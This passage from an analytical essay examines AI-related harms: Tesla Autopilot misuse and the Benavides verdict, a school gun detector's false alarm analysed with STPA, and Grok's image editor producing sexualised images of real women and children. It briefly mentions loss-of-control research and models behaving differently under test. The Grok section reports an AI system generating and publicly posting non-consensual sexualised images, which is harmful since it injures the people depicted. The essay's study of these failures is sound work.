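This evidence doesn't establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Investigators would have needed a crash rate to show that, and NHTSA concedes that the true rate is uncertain. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that police report. Inattentive people also crash cars without Autopilot, and a review limited to alleged Autopilot crashes can't show how many of these drivers would have crashed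 anyway. For more than half of the 956 crashes, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, although their conclusions were similar to those they drew from crashes with video and detailed logs.

NHTSA's narrower finding was that Tesla's safeguard treated inattentive drivers as attentive, and that other companies had already built systems that encouraged drivers to stay involved. That is enough to conclude that the misuse was foreseeable and that Tesla could have done more about it, even if Autopilot also prevented crashes that nobody counted.

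### A recall by software update

In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. The recall's official subject was "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". Tesla conceded in its filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers, even though it was telling courts that misuse was the driver's responsibility.

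The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent. According to the recall text quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the update also added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer. Tesla still did not confine the feature to the roads it was designed for.

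On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Quartz reported that the agency cited crashes of cars that already had the update, as well as its own preliminary tests. In a later letter to Tesla, the agency counted 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of which were frontal or involved a driver switching Autosteer off by accident. These crashes show that the update did not eliminate the crashes it was meant to prevent, but judging whether it failed or worked rather well across two million cars would require knowing how many there would have been without it.

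By the end of 2025, nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent figure for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

NHTSA has since shifted its attention towards Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which also requires supervision. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate investigation of that system to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

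### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, an unlit two-lane road where people often park on the shoulder. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

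McGee never denied his own fault. "I dropped my phone and looked down," he told police, and he later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at 62 miles per hour. He knew the road well because it was a few miles from his house. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

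He testified that he had understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job. He also said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle in front of it. Tesla relied on the first statement and the plaintiffs on the second, but the two are compatible, because a person can know he is responsible for driving and still take more risks if he believes the car will catch his mistakes.

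The source of that belief is less clear. The plaintiffs emphasized Tesla's marketing, including a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and optimistic statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen that video or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos online or on Tesla's website, one of which showed people using the car without their hands. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, admitted that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, though the same share of a fleet of two million would be about 140,000 drivers.

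#### Foreseeable misuse under Florida law

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in any other way the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

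A manufacturer therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that the customer broke the rules in the manual. If the manufacturer could have expected people to break them, a court considers that when judging the design. The customer's negligence also doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer's. Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes as long as each was substantial, and Judge Bloom relied on this in June 2025 when she refused to dismiss the design-defect claim before trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission that he failed to drive safely did not prove that he alone was responsible.

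#### Whether a different design would have helped

The plaintiffs made three claims, some stronger than others. They said Tesla should have made the car brake or sound a warning, kept Autopilot off roads like this one, and checked properly that McGee was paying attention.

The braking argument is the weakest one against Tesla. The recorded data showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Tesla gave a reasonable explanation, saying the detections came from "shadow mode", software that collects data for future features and has no control over the car. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and a system that braked for objects outside the lane would sometimes have braked unnecessarily with other cars close behind. McGee's foot was also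 on the accelerator, and the plaintiffs' experts would not say firmly that the emergency brake was defective. Tesla maintained that no car then on sale could have stopped. In the Uber case, by contrast, the company had switched off a brake that would probably have worked.

The evidence on restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, known as geofencing, is more mixed. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the report to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. Cadillac had a geofenced system on the market by 2019, so the technology existed. Tesla replied that this was a single model, built for hands-free driving, and that more than 70 others let drivers decide where to use their assistance features. It also argued that NHTSA had later rejected the NTSB's recommendations. The plaintiffs'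 experts conceded that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding.

The evidence about attention is much worse for Tesla. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over to clear one and then resumed using Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems had recorded all this, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

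Until this point "foreseeable" has meant that somebody at the company could have imagined the misuse, but here Tesla had a log of this driver doing it repeatedly. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. That would have required only a change to a software rule, with no camera or better perception, so the argument that Tesla's hardware was as good as anyone's in 2019 does not really answer it. The 2023 recall introduced similar suspensions, and Cummings thought that under its rules McGee would probably have been suspended on the day of the crash.

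Tesla objected that McGee was aggressive and reckless, not complacent, and that his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The second point rather helps the case against Tesla, because the car was treating him as attentive while he felt around on the floor for a phone. NHTSA found the same weakness across the frontal crashes it examined.

It is harder to say whether locking McGee out of Autopilot would have saved Benavides. He might have dropped his phone while steering by hand and reached for it anyway. Cummings agreed that it would be speculative to say otherwise, and other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. Still, a car without lane-keeping soon starts to drift when its driver stops looking, so reaching for the floor feels dangerous, which it may not with Autosteer on. It seems somewhat more likely than not that a suspension would have helped. The civil standard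 of proof only required the plaintiffs to show that it was more likely than not.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, and set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla owes only its share, which Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), McGee will not pay the 67 percent because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

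The jury's percentages divide blame rather than measure causes. If either a watchful driver or an effective lockout would have prevented the crash, it makes no sense to say that one failure contributed twice as much as the other. The jury evidently thought McGee had behaved worse, and the size of the punitive award suggests it was also very unhappy with Tesla.

Tesla's handling of the evidence may have been part of the reason. An independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had complained in August that the plaintiffs used a false story of a cover-up to inflame the jury. Either way, without the recovered data, the argument about what the car had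 detected would have been mostly guesswork, much as arguments about Tay still are.

Tesla asked for the verdict to be thrown out and warned that it would discourage innovation. It argued that almost any safety feature makes a few people more reckless, and that a manufacturer that has to pay damages for those few may not offer the feature at all. This is a serious argument when a feature prevents more deaths than it causes. It is weaker here because the plaintiffs were not asking Tesla to withdraw Autopilot, and careful drivers could still use it if Tesla locked out a driver who had ignored the warnings 23 times.

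Judge Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that were not standard in the industry. NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined that brief, argued that the award applied today's standards to a 2019 car. Tesla also has a useful precedent in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in 2025. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

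The Benavides verdict does not establish a trend, and its facts were unusual. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, whereas Benavides was a bystander who had never agreed to rely on the system, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* emphasises. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury sided with Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla usually settles cases or gets them dismissed, but it rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the Benavides trial (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, it settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

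### Planning for misuse before anyone gets hurt

Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict, and a lawsuit can begin only after someone has suffered harm. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same idea before harm occurs. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A driver who looks away because the car seems to be driving safely would easily fit this definition.

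The definition matters most in Article 9, which covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The company that puts such a system on the market must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. It must also update that estimate with what it learns from monitoring after release, and adopt measures against the risks it has found.

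Article 9 also ranks the measures a company should take. The company should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. This is close to the order that safety engineers in Leveson's tradition prefer. In 2019, Tesla relied heavily on the lowest-ranked measure, providing information. It used the manual and on-screen messages to tell drivers where to use Autosteer and how to behave, but the design let them do otherwise.

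The Act mostly does not cover Autopilot, because cars fall under the EU's separate vehicle-safety legislation, and only future vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements into account. The comparison is about the kind of duty and does not mean that Tesla would have broken the Act. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

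The United States has no general equivalent. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework describes AI systems as socio-technical and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping includes recording what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it may affect, so a company would be likely to notice foreseeable misuse at this stage. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that maps a risk and then ignores it breaks no NIST rule, although its own documents could seriously damage its case before a jury.

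Guidance of this kind depends on who helps to write it. *Troubling Translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025) examined two attempts to bring sociotechnical researchers into policymaking, one of which was the consortium that NIST assembled around its AI Safety Institute. It found that "translating" research into simpler language for officials, as researchers are often urged to do, was not enough, and that influence depended on building relationships with policymakers and practitioners. It recommends that academics use existing government routes into policymaking, which many of them may not know about. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, an institute for this kind of research, so they have a professional interest in the conclusion. But the Autopilot record supports it. The NTSB's advice to limit such systems to suitable conditions was in plain English, yet Tesla did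 not answer it, and the NTSB can only make recommendations.

### Where the duty stops

Neither Florida law nor the AI Act holds a company responsible for everything its customers do. The plaintiffs in Benavides accepted that a manufacturer can escape liability if the driver's conduct was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Tesla quoted a Florida ruling that a manufacturer is not responsible for "every possible, creative misuse" that consumers can think of.

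Whether a misuse counts as bizarre depends largely on how specifically one describes it. Tesla described McGee as speeding in the dark, with a foot on the accelerator and one hand groping for a phone, before going through a stop sign and into a car parked off the road. Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence, but drivers very commonly look at their phones and miss stop signs. Similarly, the attack on Tay was predictable even though its exact phrase was not. The general description is the right one for design because a lockout works the same way whatever the driver has dropped.

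Foreseeability is not enough for liability either. Drunk driving is foreseeable, yet the jury in the earlier Autopilot trial did not blame Tesla for a crash involving a driver who had been drinking. Florida courts also require that the design be unreasonably dangerous, and they judge it by the technology available when the manufacturer built the product. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar limit. It covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so it creates no duty to prevent misuse that is easy to foresee but impossible to prevent.

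A company can also foresee more misuse as it collects more data. McGee's habits might have been hard to anticipate in a design meeting, but Tesla had them on record well before the crash. Holding companies responsible for ignoring what they have recorded could tempt them to record less. The AI Act partly prevents this by requiring companies to monitor high-risk systems after release. American product-liability law has no equally general requirement, and the plaintiffs could use McGee's 23 strikeouts only because Tesla had recorded them.

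## A school gun detector: an ordinary error and an armed response

On the evening of 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos with friends while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Software connected to the school's cameras flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. Police arrived nineteen minutes later, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the empty bag.

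Nobody at Kenwood misused the detector, whereas Tay's attackers wanted the chatbot to misbehave and McGee had repeatedly ignored his car's warnings. Allen was eating a snack, and the principal whose call brought the police was passing on a warning about a gun. The case therefore tests whether sociotechnical accounts help to explain failures that involve no misuse.

### From the camera to the police

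The software, Gun Detect, is made by Omnilert, a Virginia company. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how it works. The program scores how likely an object is to be a firearm, and Omnilert's monitoring staff review anything above a set threshold before forwarding it to the school. In Baltimore County, trained staff in the district's safety office then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Principals get the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

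The district's timeline shows that reviewers had cancelled the Kenwood alert before anyone called the police. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., after Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and judged that it closely resembled a gun. By 7:06 three more people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a school safety facilitator from the county police department. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

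Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated what happened in the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report. The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings. Zooming in like this on a phone made the cancellation notice easy to overlook. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from the police that the school grounds were clear.

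Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that some of the officers who drove to the school second-guessed the alert on camera. The department later said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That may be true of the officers who went to the school, but it is a weaker defence of the department, because one of its own staff had helped to cancel the alert.

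### What Omnilert and the district said

Omnilert said its technology had worked as intended. Its spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it had caused the mistake, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert would not release the image, citing its privacy policy. The inspector general put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

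Omnilert's defence is reasonable if it refers only to the detector, which is meant to pass doubtful images to people. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. But the defence doesn't address the reviewers who forwarded the image, or the text messages in which the cancellation was so easy to miss, and Omnilert supplied those too.

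The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer, but three days after the incident said that administrators were expected to work directly with the central safety staff. If even the spokesperson was unsure of the procedure, it is hard to blame a principal for getting it wrong in the evening with what looked like a gun on the screen. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance logs.

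Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none because, The Baltimore Banner reports, the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Ignoring race as an input doesn't rule out bias, though. The health-care model described earlier underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs, and a gun detector could likewise misread objects more often when they are in dark-skinned hands. Checking for this would require comparing false alarms across groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

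The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

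In November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials, alleging that police had handcuffed all four of them. They seek damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district is standing by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), and its contract runs until 2027.

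Maryland is also studying weapons detection in its schools, under a law passed before the Kenwood case became public. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) defines the task as identifying ways to detect deadly weapons and report them rapidly to the police, but the difficulty at Kenwood was in withdrawing a report.

### A hazard analysis, step by step

STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, is meant to catch problems like this before anyone gets hurt. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in a 2018 handbook. Anyone who applies them to Kenwood now has the benefit of hindsight, but the district could have taken the same steps when it bought the system in 2023.

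#### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by listing the losses, the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. Here, one loss is that an attacker shoots someone at the school, and another is that police injure or wrongly detain an unarmed person. Schools buy gun detectors to prevent shootings, so a team that listed only the shooting would probably regard every faster way of alerting the police as an improvement.

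The analyst then asks which states of the system could lead to these losses. A shooting becomes more likely if someone has a gun and nobody who could respond knows about it. A wrongful detention becomes likely if armed police are responding to a person who has no gun. At Kenwood, that hazard arose when the police set out, several minutes before they reached Allen.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint by reversing a hazard. In this case, the constraint is that armed police must not respond to someone who has no gun. The study also adds a fallback for when the system breaks a constraint. Here, if police are already on their way, someone must notice the mistake and call them off. That could have happened in the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival.

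#### The control structure

The next step is to map who or what can act and what information each has. In STPA, every controller acts on a model of the situation, which feedback is supposed to keep up to date.

| Controller | What it can do | What it had to go on at Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Flag an image | Camera frames |
| Omnilert's reviewers | Forward the flag or discard it | The flagged image |
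| District safety office | Validate the alert and notify police, or cancel it | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| Principal | Officially, nothing; in practice, contact the resource officer | The alert, the video and an easily missed cancellation |
| School resource officer | Call the precinct | The principal's report |
| Precinct and responding officers | Go to the school, stop and search people | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

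The district's written procedure has one route from an alert to the police, through the safety office. The table shows a second, through the principal and the resource officer. The safety office's cancellation of the alert closed only the first route. The inspector general also noted that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, as WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports.

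#### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each action in the structure and asks how it could be unsafe. The handbook gives four standard ways. For the action "tell the police that someone has a gun", they are:

- Nobody does it when it is needed. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a sixteen-year-old, Josselin Corea Escalante, but it gave no alert before the shooting began. Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, and a survivor sued the company in May 2026.
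- Someone does it when it creates a hazard, because there is no gun. This is what happened at Kenwood.
- Someone does it too early, too late or in the wrong order, for example before the reviewers have looked at the image. If Allen really had been holding a gun, the principal's report would have come thirteen minutes after the alert, which could easily have been too late.
- Someone stops too soon or continues too long. This applies only to actions that last for some time, so the analyst has to consider the police response instead of the phone call. Officers could keep a student in handcuffs after finding only a snack, or leave before finding a gun that is really there.

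#### Scenarios and requirements

The last step is to write scenarios that explain why someone might take the unsafe action. At Kenwood, the principal might have reported a cancelled alert because enlarging the image hid the cancellation notice. The principal might also have believed that the rules required reporting it, as the spokesperson at first did, or have failed to reach the safety staff and decided that a needless call was better than a missed gun. A screenshot may explain the resource officer's mistake. The students' complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert, which would not have changed when someone cancelled the original.

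The analyst also has to consider safe actions that have no effect. The safety office made the right decision within two minutes, but its decision did not control what the principal, the resource officer or the precinct did next.

Each scenario suggests requirements, and most of them fall outside the model:

- The model should flag fewer harmless objects without missing more guns. Its probabilities should also be accurate. The lawsuit alleges that it gave a 90 percent probability of a gun at Kenwood, which is useful to a reviewer only if about nine in ten alerts with that score really involve one.
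- The alert software should put the cancellation across the image itself, on every phone that received the alert, so that nobody can zoom past it. Each image should also carry a time and a prompt to check whether the alert is still active.
- The school district should let only its safety office report alerts to the police, and should have someone there to answer principals whenever the cameras are running.
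- The police should check an alert's status with the safety office before sending officers, tell those officers that the report came from software, and recall them if the safety office has cancelled it.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, calls for similar measures for dispatchers on its page *Omnilert*. It also wants cancellations to go into the dispatch system automatically.

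Extra checks take time, and a delay during a shooting could lead to deaths. But the safety office needed only two minutes to review the Kenwood image, and a dispatcher would only have to ask what the office had decided. These rules also would not prevent a teacher who sees a gun from calling the police immediately.

Another option is to stop sending unreviewed alerts to principals. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year as Baltimore County but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Leaving principals out removes a part from the system, so it should appeal even to people who share Perrow's worry that safeguards add complexity. But if the security team wrongly dismisses a real gun, nobody else at the school will have seen the alert. Baltimore County's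 spokesperson also pointed out that her district has far more students.

### What a more accurate detector would have achieved

A better model would not have flagged Allen's hand, so there would have been no alert to misread. A better procedure would also have prevented the harm, so it is more useful to compare how well each change would protect future students.

Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County, according to Matthews. The district still received thousands of alerts in about two years, and fewer than 1 percent of them required notifying the police. If the two percentages cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required it. The lawsuit cites the 1 percent figure as evidence of a false-positive rate above 99 percent. That overstates the rate, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons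 or other objects that deserved a closer look. But guns are so rare in schools that even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms.

Even if Omnilert had cut those false alarms by nine-tenths, the district would still have received hundreds of them, and any one could have led a principal to make the same mistake. Letting only the safety office report alerts would have prevented principals from making that mistake. A better model would still be worth having, because the safety office could itself mistake something for a gun.

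Fewer false alarms could also make people trust each alert more, much as drivers relax when Autopilot rarely needs correcting. A principal who has seen fifty harmless alerts will probably hesitate before reporting another, but one who has never seen a false alarm may not. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in schools, so it is only a reason for caution. It is more certain that if Omnilert reduced false alarms by raising the same model's alert threshold, it would miss more guns, and the Nashville shooting shows how bad a miss can be.

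Researchers who classify incidents can also put too much weight on the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* records the Kenwood case as primarily a robustness failure, meaning the model was unreliable, and lists "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure. In fact, Omnilert's staff confirmed the image and the safety office then rejected it. The missing step was a check between the principal's report and the police response. The study is more accurate where it calls the model's error ordinary and attributes the severity to the escalation procedure, but its coding rules allow only one primary cause per incident.

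Hospitals have had a similar experience with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 on TREWS, a system used in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest. The study was not a randomised trial, and clinicians may have responded fastest to patients who differed in ways the adjustment missed. The result is also old by the standards of AI. But the software had flagged the patients in both groups, so its accuracy at spotting sepsis can't explain the difference.

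### What STPA costs, and how well it works

A full STPA takes far more work than the sketch above, which examined only one action closely. An analyst would have to ask the same four questions about every action in the table, write scenarios for each answer, and revise them whenever the district changed its procedures. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the volume of documents as a burden even for a team building a small, five-component system, and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. That could save a lot of time, though somebody would still have to describe the school's informal habits to the model.

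Hazard analysis can find serious defects with modest effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the figure is a judgement made in hindsight.

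STPA also depends on what the analysts think to include. If the Baltimore County team had drawn its control structure from the written procedure, the principal would have appeared as someone who receives information and does nothing with it. To find the other route, the team would have had to ask what a principal would actually do after seeing a picture of a student with a gun. STPA prompts that question by requiring analysts to consider everyone who could act, but it can't ensure that they answer it well. Charles County, by contrast, kept principals off the alert list, for a reason that Stoddard explained in terms of common sense.

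Since 2025 researchers have applied STPA to a wide range of AI systems. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses it to help design software that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators understand the danger. *E-LENS* (2025) uses it to assess the ethics of AI systems, counting damage to fairness or reputation as a loss. Other papers apply it to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities of the model in use. This is sensible, but it is much harder to check than whether someone has cancelled an alert, because an engineer would first have to measure those capabilities, and the model may behave differently under test.

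These studies are mainly evidence that STPA can identify plausible hazards and requirements for AI. There is very little evidence that using it reduces harm. A convincing test would compare similar organisations that did and did not use the method, and count what went wrong afterwards. School gun detection might be a good place to run this test, since many districts use the same product under different procedures and false alarms are frequent enough to count.

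## Grok's image editor, 2025 to 2026: misuse or product design

Unlike the Kenwood gun detector case, this one involved misuse. Around New Year 2026, thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X (formerly Twitter), to turn ordinary photographs, mostly of women and sometimes of children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Its developer, xAI, blames those users. Two American states allege in court that the company chose the weak safeguards that made the misuse possible.

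### How a stranger could alter someone's photograph

The fullest chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation of xAI and its sister company X Corp., the operator of X. People could reach Grok through a chat window inside X, a separate app and website, or a public account called @Grok. xAI let the public account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a new model that was better at keeping a face recognisable after an edit.

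Altering someone else's photo with Grok took no skill. When someone posted a photo, anyone else could reply to it, name @Grok and say what to change, and the account would post the altered photo publicly in the same thread, without anyone asking the person in the picture. On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI also added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button opened the editor on Grok's website.

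xAI and X Corp. say they began investigating sexualised images on 28 December, the day @Grok posted an apology for one that showed two young girls. Three days later Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The edit button had been live for most of that earlier period, so it alone doesn't explain the jump. Musk's post is a likelier trigger, although users were also copying one another.

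### What the researchers counted

The first large measurement came from AI Forensics, a European research group. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by content. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as image requests. The group's later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 as image requests, which the original data don't support.

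Bouchaud separately collected 20,000 images that the account had made that week for about 8,500 users, and used a Google model to classify the people in them. About 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 2 percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

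The most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk once sued over its research on X. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised and identified 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaling the 101 up to all 4.6 million images gives a little over 23,000.

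The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, although it is often reported as "at least 23,000". It is scaled up from only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could move it further. Bouchaud found only 30 such images in a sample of the same size. The count may be lower because the dates only partly overlapped and the Center's definition also included sexual poses. Even Bouchaud's rate would imply about 7,000 such images across the 4.6 million.

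None of these studies measured consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the requests. The Center's total of three million sexualised images must therefore include some that adults requested of themselves. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the account's images were sexualised images of women.

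### Why protections aimed at users missed the people harmed

In Bouchaud's sample, 95 percent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those replies the user mentioning Grok had not written the original post. People therefore mostly used the account on material that somebody else had posted. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so they don't directly show how many edits lacked consent. Many of the people in the photos had accounts on X but weren't the ones using Grok. Others may have had no account, since a friend, a school or an employer can post someone's picture.

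Most safeguards in consumer software work through the user, so they do little to protect someone whose photo the user edits. A user who accepts the terms of service can't consent for the woman in a photo. A warning tells the user about a harm he may well intend. Parents can restrict their own child's account, but not the account of a stranger who has found the child's picture. A strict age check would stop children from using the editor but still let adults use it on pictures of children. Naibel Benavides was also a bystander, but the driver who killed her did not want to crash, so a warning that he heeded would have protected them both.

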